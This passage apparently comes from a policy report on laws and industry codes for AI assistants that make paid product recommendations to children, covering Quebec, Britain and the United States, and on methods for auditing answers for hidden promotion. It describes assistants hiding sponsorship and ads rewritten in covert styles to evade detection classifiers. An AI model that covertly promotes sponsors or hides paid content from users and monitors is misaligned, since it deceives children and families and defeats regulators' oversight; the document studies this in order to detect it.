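Consumers have also sued companies. In November 2018, Quebec's Superior Court allowed a father to bring a class action alleging that McDonald's illegally advertised Happy Meal toys to children. Authorising a class action means only that the claim is arguable. In December 2022, the court authorised another against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, but the parents' main complaint was that the game is addictive. The General Mills case is a closer precedent for advertising in games, since the company used games to promote its cereal.

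### Higher fines since January 2025

A fine of $44,000 would hardly trouble a company of Saputo's size. On 5 January 2025 Quebec raised the maximum fines for breaking the Act. For advertising to children under 13, CTV News' *Fines increasing for breaking Quebec Consumer Protection Act* reports these limits:

maximum fine for an individual = $62,500

maximum fine for a company = the larger of $125,000 and 5% of worldwide turnover

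Five percent of turnover exceeds $125,000 once turnover is above $2.5 million. A company with a turnover of $1 billion could face a fine of up to $50 million, and a repeat offence doubles the fine. But Saputo apparently paid the minimum when the maximum was already far higher, so a higher maximum will deter companies only if prosecutors seek large fines and courts impose them.

The Office de la protection du consommateur can also act without a prosecution. Its 2025 brief lists reminders, notices of non-compliance that stay on the Office's website for three years, and injunctions. The Office's president can also accept a company's voluntary undertaking to change its practices, which the government can then extend to a whole industry. Undertakings could be useful with AI assistants because they might require companies to keep records of paid recommendations, whereas a fine only punishes past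 advertising.

The president can directly impose smaller penalties, up to $3,500 a day for companies according to CTV News, but only for "objectively observable" breaches, such as hidden fees. This power seems poorly suited to advertising to children because section 249 requires an overall judgement based on three criteria.

### Whether the ban works

Advertising from outside Quebec limits the ban's effect but has also helped researchers measure it. Quebec's broadcasters had to stop advertising to children, but families could still watch American channels, which English-speaking children watched more than French-speaking children did.

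Marvin Goldberg used this difference in *A Quasi-Experiment Assessing the Effectiveness of TV Advertising Directed to Children* (1990), which found that English-speaking children in Montreal recognised more of the toys on the market and had more children's cereals at home than French-speaking children. Within both language groups, children who watched more American commercial television also had more of these cereals at home. This makes it less likely that culture alone explains the gap between the groups, but Goldberg didn't randomly assign children to watch American television. Parents who let their children watch a lot of it may also be more willing to buy sugary cereal.

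Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis studied spending in *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children* (2011), using household surveys from 1984 to 1992. They reasoned that the ban should mainly affect French-speaking families with children in Quebec. They therefore compared these families with households that had no children, with English-speaking households and with households in neighbouring Ontario. A simplified version of the calculation is

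effect = (Q₁ − Q₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

where Q is the share of French-speaking Quebec households buying fast food in a given week, O is the share in Ontario, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for households with and without children. Suppose that the shares in Quebec are 30% with children and 25% without, and those in Ontario are 40% and 28%. Having children then goes with an increase of 5 points in Quebec and 12 in Ontario, so the estimated effect of the ban is −7 points. Subtracting the childless households removes any general difference in how much people in the two provinces like fast food.

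Dhar and Baylis estimated that the ban made affected households 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week and reduced spending by about US$88 million a year. Their data start four years after the ban, so they could compare groups living under different conditions, but not the same groups before and after it. If French-speaking parents were already less inclined than other parents to take their children out for fast food, Dhar and Baylis would have wrongly attributed that difference to the ban.

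For *Food Marketing on Children's Television in Two Different Policy Environments* (2011), Monique Potvin Kent and colleagues recorded the television that children aged 10 to 12 in Quebec and Ontario liked to watch. They concluded that Quebec's ban didn't seem to reduce the amount of food advertising these children saw, but did seem to affect which foods companies advertised and how. This is plausible because the Act prohibits only advertising directed at children. A plain commercial for a family restaurant can be legal even during a programme that many eleven-year-olds watch.

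The three studies can all be right. A ban may make advertising less appealing to children, and so reduce what they ask for, even if it doesn't reduce the number of commercials they see. But all of this evidence is about television, where every viewer of a channel sees the same commercial.

### Applying the test to an assistant's answer

Suppose the nine-year-old with the birthday question lives in Montreal, and the speaker replies, "The Tumblecraft Castle! Your friend could build a magic kingdom with a real drawbridge. Lots of kids want one this year, so ask your mum or dad to get it before the party." Tumblecraft's maker has paid for the recommendation. No known court decision covers such an answer, so how the test applies has to be reasoned out.

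The answer is very probably an advertising message with a commercial purpose, because it promotes a product on sale in Quebec and the payment shows that the promotion was intentional. The toy castle also clearly meets the product criterion, since it is essentially for children.

To assess how an advertisement is presented, the Office de la protection du consommateur tells businesses to look for childlike language and themes such as magic and adventure. The magic kingdom fits, and the appeal to what other kids want speaks to a child's concerns. It wouldn't help the company that the model composed these words itself, because the test is the general impression they give. Mentioning a parent wouldn't help either, because the child is still the target of the persuasion.

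Time and place are harder to judge. One child asked the question and was the only person to hear the answer, so children made up the whole audience. The company might argue, though weakly, that the relevant audience is everyone who uses the speaker. If 8% of the people who hear the Tumblecraft recommendation are under 13, that share would be below the 15% threshold in the Office's television guide. But a broadcaster sends the same commercial to everybody, whereas the speaker generated this answer for one child. The argument would also fail under the guide itself, which treats a toy advertisement whose design would interest children as illegal even if they are a small share of the audience.

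The audience would matter more if the speaker had answered, "The Tumblecraft Castle has 300 pieces and a drawbridge, and costs $100," because that wording isn't especially childlike. If the audience is the child, the answer is still illegal advertising for a toy, but it might be legal if the audience is all the speaker's users. A company could also say that it had no way of knowing a child was asking, which would be more convincing for a shared kitchen speaker than for a talking doll.

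The original answer wouldn't qualify for any of the exceptions. It isn't in a magazine, on a package or about a show, and telling the child to ask a parent for the toy would break the exceptions' conditions anyway.

Both companies could be liable under section 252. The speaker's company prepared and delivered the message, and the toymaker paid to have it delivered. P2P's guilty plea over the Igor muffins suggests that an agency that wrote the instruction in the system prompt could be liable too. It is less clear whether the firm that trained the language model would be liable if it knew nothing about Tumblecraft.

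If nobody paid, the case would be much harder to make. The Office's view of unsponsored posts suggests that a lack of payment doesn't settle the matter. But the Act defines an advertising message by what it is intended to do. An influencer who praises a toy for free has still decided to praise it, whereas a model that names Tumblecraft because of a preference it picked up in training may be carrying out nobody's intention. A prosecutor could argue that the company intended its speaker to recommend products in general, especially if it earns money from the shopping list. If that argument failed, the answer might affect the child just as a paid recommendation would without legally being advertising.

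The ban therefore covers openly labelled advertising to children as well as hidden advertising. Hiding the payment could be a separate offence, because the Act prohibits businesses from leaving out an important fact when they address a consumer. In its brief, the Office de la protection du consommateur applies this rule to influencers who don't make clear that a post is an advertisement.

### When two people see different advertisements

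The Office de la protection du consommateur warns in its brief that personalised online advertising can make illegal advertisements difficult to detect and document. People in the same region who watch the same television programme will generally see the same commercials, whereas two people who open the same web page at the same moment may see different advertisements, chosen to suit their profiles and interests. This problem applies even more strongly to AI assistants, although the brief mentions artificial intelligence only in its introduction, as one reason companies have moved towards digital business.

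Detecting an advertisement and documenting it are separate difficulties. Coalition Poids could detect the Top Dogs commercial by watching a children's channel and document it with a date and time that the Office could check. On a personalised web page, an inspector who visits as an adult may never see the toy advertisement that a child saw. A parent who happens to notice it can at least preserve it with a screenshot.

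Unless someone is recording, a family has no equivalent of a screenshot for what a kitchen speaker said, and the child may get a different answer by asking again. The adult groups behind several of the Quebec cases would therefore have to learn about the answer from the child, and a nine-year-old who took it for friendly advice would have no reason to report it.

The company may have a log of the conversation, and it would know about the payment. The Office believes it can prosecute foreign companies that have a "real and substantial" connection with Quebec, and broadcasting an advertisement there can help establish one. The Office acknowledges that getting evidence from a foreign company may be difficult, especially if the company refuses to cooperate.

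## The British and American advertising codes for children

Britain and the United States let companies advertise to children but expect children to be able to recognise the advertising. In both countries the advertising industry wrote most of the detailed rules, and public authorities can use consumer law where the industry's own bodies have no power. Most of these rules are older than AI assistants. In Britain, eight in ten children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

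### How the British system works

The British advertising industry set up the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) in 1961 to write its rules, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) to enforce them. The CAP Code covers advertising outside television and radio. Online, it applies to any space a company pays for, and to the company's own pages if they are directly connected to selling something.

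Anyone can complain to the ASA, and a single complaint can lead to a ruling. Clifford Chance's *The Advertising Brief* (2026) describes one such ruling against Zing, a toothpaste company, over a five-star rating in its Facebook ads. The ASA can't impose fines, but it publishes its rulings, tells companies not to use an ad again in the same form, and can work with online platforms to remove ads.

According to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*, the ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints that year, and companies changed or withdrew 22,383 ads because of its work. The ASA also looks for problems itself, which took up 5% of its regulatory resources in 2012 and 45% by the end of 2025. Its software scanned nearly 60 million online ads in 2025 and flagged possible breaches for people to review. Such monitoring is especially important for children's advertising because, as the ASA acknowledges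 in a briefing for policymakers, children are unlikely to complain about ads they see online.

### The rules on recognition and on children

The CAP Code requires every ad to be obviously identifiable as an ad, whatever the age of its audience. An ad must also make its commercial intent clear if the context doesn't.

The ASA also publishes the code's rules on children, which define a child as anyone under 16. Companies must not exploit children's credulity, loyalty, vulnerability or lack of experience, make them feel inferior or unpopular for not buying something, or encourage them to pester their parents. Ads must not directly urge children to buy a product or to persuade an adult to buy it for them. Companies also must not aim an ad at children if it makes a direct appeal to buy and lets people order without meeting the seller. These rules apply even when an ad is labelled as advertising,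 so a labelled ad that tells a child to ask for a toy still breaks the code.

In 2017 CAP added guidance for children under 12. CAP's *Recognition of advertising* calls for "enhanced" disclosure when an online ad meets three conditions:

- its content or the choice of medium directs it at under-12s,
- it is highly immersive, like a game or a story, or closely integrated with the content around it, and
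- children are unlikely to identify it clearly from the context.

The disclosure should be prominent and interrupt the child, ideally before the ad begins. It should also make clear who is advertising and that the purpose is commercial. For instance, CAP suggests that a video blogger start by saying which company gave them an incentive to make the video. "Created by X" may be enough in some cases, but CAP doubts that even adults would understand "sponsored by X" or "in association with X".

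CAP believes that children have a reasonably well-developed critical understanding of advertising from about 8, and that it approaches adult levels by 12. The research on selling intent broadly supports the lower age. But CAP's definition of critical understanding includes seeing an ad as an attempt to persuade, which most of the 11- and 12-year-olds in the Perth study didn't do. Adult understanding is also a poor standard for advertising in AI assistants' speech, since most of the adults in Salvi and colleagues' experiments noticed no bias.

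### Rulings on labels, games and influencers

In June 2022 the ASA published four rulings about ads aimed at under-12s, one against Capri Sun, two against IMC Toys and one against UK Insurance. The ASA had challenged whether the ads were obviously identifiable as ads (Conventus Law), and it upheld all four cases (Osborne Clarke, 2022). Young children don't buy insurance, so the UK Insurance case suggests that the rule depends on whom an ad reaches rather than on what it sells. Under Quebec's ban, by contrast, the nature of the product is one of the main criteria.

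A label can also fail because children don't notice it. The ASA's *Children's Recognition of Online Ads* describes an ad for young children that carried the word "advertisement". The ASA still found the ad misleading because the label was only slightly larger than the content around it and in similar colours. The ASA could object in much the same way if a smart speaker announced an ad in the voice it used for the rest of the answer.

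The ruling most relevant to a chatbot's choice of words concerned a mobile game that told players to "Join now for Exclusive Member Benefits" and implied that it needed their membership and that they would miss out on becoming popular without it. The ASA ruled that this pressured young players to buy a subscription. Browne Jacobson's *Children in the digital environment* concludes from such rulings that the ASA sets a low threshold for finding a direct appeal to children. A language model can easily produce a phrase like "Join now", even if nobody at the company would have approved it.

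Influencer cases have helped to settle when a recommendation becomes an ad. In 2024 the ASA ruled against Erdem Clinic over four posts on Millie Bracewell's TikTok account. The posts made light of cosmetic surgery, weren't obviously identifiable as ads, and appeared in a context that directed them at under-18s. In another case, about a post promoting cushions through an affiliate link, the ASA found that earning a commission on sales was enough to make the post an ad, according to Osborne Clarke's *How influencer advertising can make the 'less healthy' food and drink advertising*. By the same reasoning, the affiliate links that Pouryousef and colleagues found in assistants' tools could need a label, even where the commission didn't affect which product the tool listed.

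### The consumer law behind the British code

Several of the code's rules reflect the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The act prohibits companies from hiding the commercial intent of what they tell consumers, and from using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that somebody paid for the promotion. It also bans direct appeals to children to buy advertised products or to persuade adults to buy them.

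As Browne Jacobson explains, a company can also break the act by presenting factually correct information in a way that deceives the average consumer, and the act treats children as vulnerable consumers. This could apply to the kitchen speaker that correctly said the rival set had 450 pieces but presented that as a drawback.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a government regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court. Under its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does even if another company designed or supplied it. The CMA expects businesses to supervise AI agents much as they supervise staff.

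One of the CMA's examples is a service whose agent finds the cheapest deals that match a customer's preferences. The company should disclose how the agent ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. Wu and colleagues' imaginary flight-booking website, where the models often hid the sponsorship, would not meet this requirement. A separate CMA policy paper considers an agent that shops and switches providers for a consumer. The law firm Ashurst reports that the paper includes "hidden incentives" among the risks.

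*AdTech 3.0* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, concludes that language models don't create new data protection requirements for online advertising. People still need to recognise advertising in unfamiliar forms and understand how what they type into a chatbot may affect the ads they see.

### The 2026 limits on food advertising

Since January 2026, Britain has also restricted advertising for less healthy food and drink (certain products high in fat, salt or sugar). Companies can't advertise these products on television before 9 p.m. or pay for online ads that promote an identifiable one. The online limit applies whatever the viewer's age, so a company can't avoid it by claiming not to have known that a child was watching.

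Companies may still advertise their brands. Clifford Chance reports that, in the first rulings on this exemption, the ASA upheld complaints against the supermarkets Lidl and Iceland, whose ads were meant to promote the brand but clearly showed restricted products alongside permitted ones.

In two later decisions, in November 2026, the ASA ruled against the chocolate makers Lindt and Tony's Chocolonely over paid placements on the website of Sainsbury's, another supermarket. Customers saw the placements when they searched for chocolate, according to Business Quarter's *ASA rulings expose retail advertising risks* (2026). These cases are closer to what an assistant does, because showing a paid result to somebody who searches for chocolate is not very different from making a paid suggestion to somebody who asks a chatbot for it.

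The other case concerned an Instagram ad for a cashback offer on Mars Wrigley's KIND snacks. According to Business Quarter's *ASA ruling exposes interactive advertising risks* (2026), the problem was that such an ad can reveal a specific product after the customer interacts with it. An advertiser's chatbot would probably have the same problem if it named a restricted chocolate bar only in its second reply.

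As in Quebec, complaints from campaign groups led to some of these cases. The Obesity Health Alliance complained about KIND, and Gordons' *ASA ruling on collaborative promotional advert for ‘less healthy’ foods* (2026) reports that Bite Back complained about an Easter promotion by Cadbury and the shop chain Costcutter.

### What the ASA has said about AI chatbots

In its annual report, the ASA promised to apply the advertising codes fully to "ads placed in AI-based products". But *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, its article about advertising for AI assistants, explains that the CAP Code covers only ads, not the products they promote. The ASA therefore can't comment on what an AI product does.

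Both positions make sense for simple cases. A sponsored box under a ChatGPT answer is an ad placed in an AI product, whereas bad recipe advice is the product's own behaviour. A paid sentence inside an answer is both, and the ASA would probably treat it as an ad, as it already does with paid mentions in influencers' videos, but no known ruling has decided this. The ASA's 2025 ruling against Pheon concerned an ad that portrayed a chatbot's character as under 18, not what the chatbot told its users.

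Even ChatGPT's visible ads may not have the right label. OpenAI marks them "Sponsored", but Farnham, Mason and Deamer (2026), in *Advertising in ChatGPT*, note that CAP warns against this word because people can interpret it in different ways. They expect regulators to hold advertisers ultimately responsible for complying with the rules, which would be awkward because OpenAI controls the labelling. The label also matters for any child who sees ads despite OpenAI's exclusion of under-18s.

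### CARU and its rule against blurring

The American advertising industry created the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) in 1974, after campaigners and others complained that brands were careless in advertising to children. CARU now belongs to BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs several self-regulation schemes. Mamie Kresses, then in charge of CARU, described its work at a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) workshop. The transcript is the FTC's *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* (2022).

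CARU's guidelines cover national advertising directed at children under 13 in any medium. To decide whether an ad is directed at them, CARU uses the test from the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Kresses conceded that the answer isn't always clear. Some companies try to keep a campaign away from children but don't have enough data about their audience to be sure.

CARU's rule against blurring requires advertisers to keep advertising distinct from other content. Kresses explained that designers can do this with wording, text size, borders, colour and disclosures. BBB National Programs' *Can Kids Tell What's an Ad?* recommends plain phrases such as "This is an ad" or "I am getting paid by [Brand]". Most of the other suggestions are visual, so they are of little use on a smart speaker without a screen.

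A product can appear in a game or video without counting as advertising. Kresses showed the workshop a mocked-up virtual world with a sign that read "Grab your gear here". If the gear copied real products, the sign would probably be an advertisement. Otherwise, the world might be just a game. CARU looks at whether the content endorses a particular product and how the product appears, so an assistant that recommends Tumblecraft by name is much closer to advertising than one that mentions it in a story.

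CARU looks for breaches itself and checks ads before publication for companies that ask. It can't fine anyone, but it can refer a case to the FTC. It referred Musical.ly, the video app that became TikTok, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5.7 million to settle the FTC's allegations that it had illegally collected children's personal information.

In another case, in 2022, CARU found fault with the privacy and advertising practices of the mobile game *SpongeBob: Krusty Cook-Off*. The publisher, Tilting Point, made some changes, but California's attorney general and the Los Angeles city attorney found continuing problems and announced a $500,000 settlement in June 2024. Both settlements were mainly about children's data, much as regulators acted on the Cayla doll's security rather than its remarks about Disney.

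### CARU's warning and risk matrix on AI

In May 2024 CARU warned companies that its guidelines also apply to generative AI. It then set up a working group of toy, game, television, food and advertising technology companies, including Hasbro and Nickelodeon. The result was BBB National Programs' *Generative AI & Kids* (2025), a matrix of eight areas of risk, with questions for companies to ask themselves and steps they could take.

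The matrix's examples of generative AI for children include smart speakers very like the kitchen speaker, smart toys, and tools that recommend toys based on a child's interests. The matrix lists "hidden marketing" as a risk under manipulation and commercialisation, and recommends disclosing advertising clearly and ending nudging.

But the matrix's only question in that area is whether the company uses children's personal information to personalise marketing. A company that had sold Tumblecraft a place in every answer could truthfully answer no if it used no personal information to do so. Under the matrix, companies should also tell children that they are talking to an AI tool and not a real person. That is useful, but it doesn't tell the child who is paying for the answer. A better question would be whether any company has paid for, or could benefit from, the assistant's recommendations.

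### American law on advertising to children

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it judges claims made to children by how ordinary children would understand them. Kresses said the FTC's deception cases involving children had mostly concerned exaggerated claims about toys and other products. Its unfairness cases had typically concerned dangerous behaviour in ads, or charges run up by children that their parents could not prevent.

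In 1978 the FTC tried to go much further, proposing in a rulemaking known as KidVid to ban all advertising to children below a certain age and some kinds of advertising to older children. Congress responded by removing the FTC's power to make rules against unfair advertising to children, and has never restored it. The FTC abandoned the proposal in 1981. It can still pursue individual companies, but it can't adopt a general ban on the grounds that advertising to young children is unfair.

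Kresses regards KidVid as a lesson in caution because the proposed bans were too broad and might not have worked. But the Supreme Court of Canada relied on the FTC staff's 1981 report when it upheld Quebec's ban. The evidence about young children was therefore good enough to support a ban in Canada, even though the attempt at one failed in the United States. The outcomes differed at least partly because of politics.

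The US Federal Communications Commission sets stricter rules for television. It limits the amount of advertising in children's programmes and prohibits host-selling, in which a character promotes products during or next to their own programme. A cartoon can be based on a toy, but ads for that toy can't appear during or next to it. These rules cover broadcast, cable and satellite television but not online content or video games.

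When a talking doll recommends its maker's other toys, the practice resembles host-selling, because a character the child knows is selling to them. The television rule doesn't apply to the doll, although CARU cautions advertisers against using programme characters in this way. Extending the rule to assistants would avoid some of the problems with disclosures, because a child wouldn't have to understand a warning about a character they trust. But it would also prevent some honest recommendations, since the doll's maker might have the best toy for the child.

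A 2023 FTC staff paper, which followed a 2022 workshop, warned about blurred advertising and recommended that marketers avoid it altogether. The paper isn't a rule, and Markey (2026) describes the FTC's warnings as "now-deleted" and links to archived copies.

### Senator Markey's letters and the states

Edward Markey, a US senator, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic on 22 January 2026, shortly before ChatGPT began showing ads. He recognised OpenAI's separation of ads from answers as an important safeguard. He was mainly concerned that companies might exploit users' emotional attachment to a chatbot, disguise ads as ordinary answers, or use private conversations to target advertising.

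Markey asked OpenAI whether it planned to include paid recommendations in ChatGPT's answers and whether it had, or intended to make, any commercial agreement that would influence how it trained the model. He also asked what users would be told if such an agreement affected an answer, and how OpenAI would check that the disclosure worked. He put similar questions to Anthropic and asked both companies to reply by 12 February.

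The question about training is the most useful because it covers promotion that neither a label beside the answer nor a leaked system prompt would reveal. The CAP and CARU rules on recognition are broad enough to cover it, but neither body has explained how it would find out about an agreement behind it. A senator's letter doesn't oblige a company to answer, but if a company falsely denied having such agreements, the denial itself could give the FTC grounds for a deception case.

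Many states are considering their own chatbot laws. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills as of August. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose supports industry standards and mandatory disclosure of paid content but opposes a ban on targeted advertising.

Utah passed a narrower law in 2025, covering mental health chatbots. It prohibits them from advertising a product in a conversation unless they clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or business relationship. The law applies to users of all ages, but it would not cover a chatbot that helps children choose presents.

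### How the two systems compare

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit | Under 16 for the rules on children; under 12 for stronger disclosure; none for the basic rule on recognition | Under 13 for CARU; none for the FTC's general law on deception |
| What counts as an ad | Marketing in paid space, or in a company's own space if directly connected to selling; a commission can be enough | For CARU, depends on whether the content endorses a product and how the product appears |
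| Monitoring | Complaints, automated scanning and test profiles posing as children | CARU's own monitoring, with advance checks on request |
| Sanction | Publicity and withdrawal of the ad (ASA); fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover (CMA) | Requests for changes and referral (CARU); legal action (FTC) |
| Speed | At most seven months from ad to reported ruling in the Zing case | 21 months from CARU's finding to the settlement over the SpongeBob game |

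Each speed comes from a single example, and they don't measure the same thing, because the American figure includes the time taken by a public authority investigation. The ASA does seem able to act quickly. It issued its first rulings on the food limits within about six months after they took effect, much faster than the Quebec prosecutions.

The British rules also cover more situations. They require an ad to be recognisable whether a child or an adult sees it, so the ASA doesn't always have to establish who the audience was. CARU does, because its guidelines apply only to advertising directed at children.

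### Whether self-regulation works

Supporters of self-regulation argue that it adapts faster than legislation, and Britain's limits on food advertising give them a good example. Legal advice in early 2025 showed that the legislation didn't clearly exempt brand advertising, although successive governments had intended it to. CAP had to consult again on its guidance, and the government delayed the start of the limits until January 2026. The CAP Code's requirement that ads be recognisable, however, can apply to a new format without being amended. CAP's chair, James Best, also argues that honest companies benefit from the rules because people respond better to advertising they trust.

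In 2025 the ASA collected 50,000 pieces of content from 390 British influencers on Instagram and TikTok and checked a sample of the likely ads. About 57% followed the disclosure rules, 9% used unclear labels and 34% had no disclosure. In 2021 the compliance rate was 35%, but that study covered only Instagram, so some of the improvement may come from adding TikTok.

The ASA found much higher compliance among paid alcohol ads. It used language models to check nearly 6,000 of them, and 96% appeared to follow the alcohol rules. Those rules cover an ad's content, and everyone involved already knew that the material was advertising. Influencers, by contrast, have to disclose that they are advertising, which might put off their audience. An AI assistant's company would have the same reason not to disclose a paid recommendation, so the 57% rate for influencers is probably a better guide than the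 96% to how well such companies would comply.

The ASA set up avatars, online profiles that imitate the browsing of children and other users, and recorded 82,657 times when they received an ad. Only 133 of these broke the rules on age-restricted products such as alcohol and gambling, and 50 of the 133 went to a child's profile. The ASA gives those 50 as 0.06% of the total, but the total includes ads served to profiles that weren't posing as children, so the rate for children must be somewhat higher. More importantly, the test only measured whether children's profiles received ads for age-restricted products, so it doesn't show whether a child could tell that a toy recommendation was an ad.

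Critics can also point to the weak penalties. Clifford Chance suggests that Zing may have avoided a heavier penalty because the complaint went to the ASA and not to the CMA, which could have fined it. Withdrawing an ad does a company little harm once the campaign has finished. The industry funds the ASA and created CARU, which gives both bodies an interest in keeping companies willing to take part.

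The ASA can still be useful without the power to fine, because bad publicity hurts well-known brands and most companies would rather avoid it. Its bigger weakness with AI assistants is that, unlike the CMA, it cannot legally require a company to hand over documents that could serve as evidence, such as a contract with a toymaker.

In *ASA publishes results of 'cutting-edge' trial using AI to monitor alcohol ads* (2026), RPC expects automated monitoring to reduce the ASA's reliance on complaints. That is plausible for ads in feeds and search results. But the ASA says that AI tools can't replace many of the subtle judgements its staff make, and deciding whether a chatbot's praise amounts to advertising would often require such a judgement.

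### The birthday question under both codes

If a British nine-year-old asked the kitchen speaker to suggest a present and Tumblecraft's maker had paid for the answer, that answer would very probably be an ad under the CAP Code, and the speaker would have to make that obvious. The company might argue that the speaker serves the whole household and doesn't direct its answers at under-12s. Even if the ASA agreed, the general rule on recognition would still apply, and an unmarked recommendation would break it.

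If CAP's stronger guidance did apply, the disclosure would have to come before the recommendation, name the toymaker and explain the commercial purpose in words a child could understand. A separate voice announcing an advert and explaining that Tumblecraft's maker is paying for it would come close to meeting these requirements, but "Sponsored by Tumblecraft" would not.

The offer to add the castle to the shopping list is a separate problem. If saying yes places an order, the offer is a direct appeal to buy that comes with the means to do so, and the code doesn't allow companies to aim such appeals at children. The case is less clear if a parent reviews the list later, but a cautious company would leave out the offer. Telling a child to "ask your mum or dad to get it" would break both the code and consumer law, even with a disclosure.

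In the United States, the result would depend more on the device. A talking doll is plainly for children, so CARU would expect the doll to say that its recommendation is an ad. An ordinary kitchen speaker might not count as directed at under-13s unless it had a children's mode or a child's profile. Even where CARU's guidelines don't apply, the FTC could treat a hidden payment as deceptive, but it would have to learn of the payment and choose to bring a case.

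The CAP Code can apply when a smart speaker recommends its maker's own toy, even though nobody has to pay for the mention, because the code covers marketing in a company's own space. CAP normally considers further labels unnecessary there, since people who visit a toymaker's website know whose it is. That reasoning wouldn't hold for a child who asks a speaker about presents and may not know that its maker also sells toys.

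If the model names Tumblecraft only because of a preference it picked up in training, neither code would seem to require a label. On the ASA's account, this would be an AI product's behaviour, not an ad. The CMA might still have a case if the company claimed its recommendations were impartial while knowing they weren't. To tell this answer from a paid one, a regulator would need the company's contracts or some way of testing the assistant.

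## Detecting promotion from a model's answers

An outside auditor usually has only black-box access to an assistant, which means they can send it questions and read the answers but cannot see how the model produced them. The auditor can use software to check the wording of each answer for signs of promotion. They can also collect hundreds of answers and count how often each brand comes up, which may expose promotion that is hard to notice in any single answer.

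### Judging one answer at a time

Heineking and colleagues tested how well seven classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, could detect ads in answers. The dataset held 30,731 answers from Brave Search, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat, mostly to questions on subjects that advertisers compete for, such as last-minute travel deals. Its creators had language models insert a product into some of these, which produced another 13,996 answers. The researchers trained the classifiers on most of the answers and tested them on 6,220, of which 1,904 contained ads.

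Heineking and colleagues then acted as advertisers trying to evade the classifiers, using language models to rewrite the test ads in four styles. Each style is either overt (meant to attract attention) or covert (meant to avoid it), and appeals to either reason or emotion. The table gives an invented example of each style and the share of ads that three of the classifiers found. The ads in the last four rows were written by newer models than those used to create the training data.

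| Style | Invented example | ModernBERT | MiniLM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training ads | | 99.8% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| Overt, emotional | "Nothing makes a birthday magical like the Tumblecraft Castle!" | 99.9% | 93.2% | 71.1% |
| Overt, rational | "The Tumblecraft Castle is the best buy, with 300 pieces and a working drawbridge." | 99.7% | 80.5% | 67.4% |
| Covert, emotional | "Some friends love making up stories around a set like the Tumblecraft Castle." | 98.8% | 71.2% | 43.1% |
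| Covert, rational | "Sets with moving parts include the Tumblecraft Castle, which has a drawbridge." | 98.9% | 62.7% | 43.0% |

This version of ModernBERT labels every word using the whole answer as context. MiniLM classifies two sentences at a time, and the random forest only checks which words a sentence contains. Across the seven classifiers, covert ads were harder to find than overt ones in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 26. Emotional ads were often easier to find than rational ones, perhaps because a model needs extra vocabulary to create a feeling. A toymaker trying to avoid detection would do best to have the speaker mention a feature or two in passing.

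Classifiers also raise false alarms. Researchers therefore often report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really contain an ad) with recall (the share of ads found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ModernBERT scored 0.997 on familiar ads and 0.992 on covert, rational ads by newer models. Between the same two sets, MiniLM's score fell from 0.957 to 0.760 and the random forest's from 0.898 to 0.554.

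Ads made up 31% of the answers in this test, an unusually high share, which makes precision look better than it would be in practice. Suppose that only 100 of an assistant's 10,000 answers contained ads, all of them covert and rational. ModernBERT would find about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 22 clean answers, so roughly four in five of its warnings would be right. MiniLM would find about 63 and wrongly flag about 100 clean answers, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

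Results were much worse in a 2025 contest at Touché, a yearly research workshop. Four teams entered the advertising task, according to *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025). *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.773 for the best classifier and 0.639 for the runner-up. One entry found every ad, but only by flagging practically every answer. Much of the gap is probably because the contestants were given an older collection of ads to train on, whereas ModernBERT trained on ads from the same collection as its first test. In the ad-writing half of the contest, JU-NLP's fine-tuned model did best, getting 28% of its ads past the organisers' classifier.

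All these classifiers look for text that a model added to a finished answer. In a typical example from Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* (2026), a user asks for a cheap cold brew coffee maker. The original answer lists three, starting with one from OXO that it calls "a great choice for those with limited space". The inserted ad comes at the end and recommends a tea company's bottle. A classifier is scored as fully correct if it flags the bottle and not the OXO recommendation. If OXO had paid to be listed first, the answer could have read exactly the same, with no added passage to find.

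ModernBERT's near-perfect score is therefore good evidence that software can find ads inserted into an answer, but not that it can find an answer that favours a sponsor throughout. Heineking and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to test answers that a model biases from the start. Recognising such a bias requires some idea of what an unbiased answer would have been. The programme of the 2026 contest (Touché, 2026) lists an entry that uses "neutral reference embeddings", so at least one team has tried some form of neutral comparison.

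### Comparing many answers

An auditor who suspects the kitchen speaker of promoting Tumblecraft puts the same questions, called matched prompts, to the speaker and to a reference model. The questions have to be the same because questions about castles will bring up Tumblecraft more often than questions about board games. The auditor also has to ask each question several times, since a language model's word choice is partly random.

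In one careful audit, Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers from three AI search engines. They used 80 shopping questions based on what people search for, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. They asked each question with and without descriptions of an imaginary buyer, and with web search on and off, repeating each combination ten times. A separate model then listed the brands in each answer. In a manual check of 30 answers, 96% of the names it extracted were correct.

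The number of repeats an auditor needs depends on how much the answers vary. Žatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, measures this with a reliability score:

G = V / (V + R/n)

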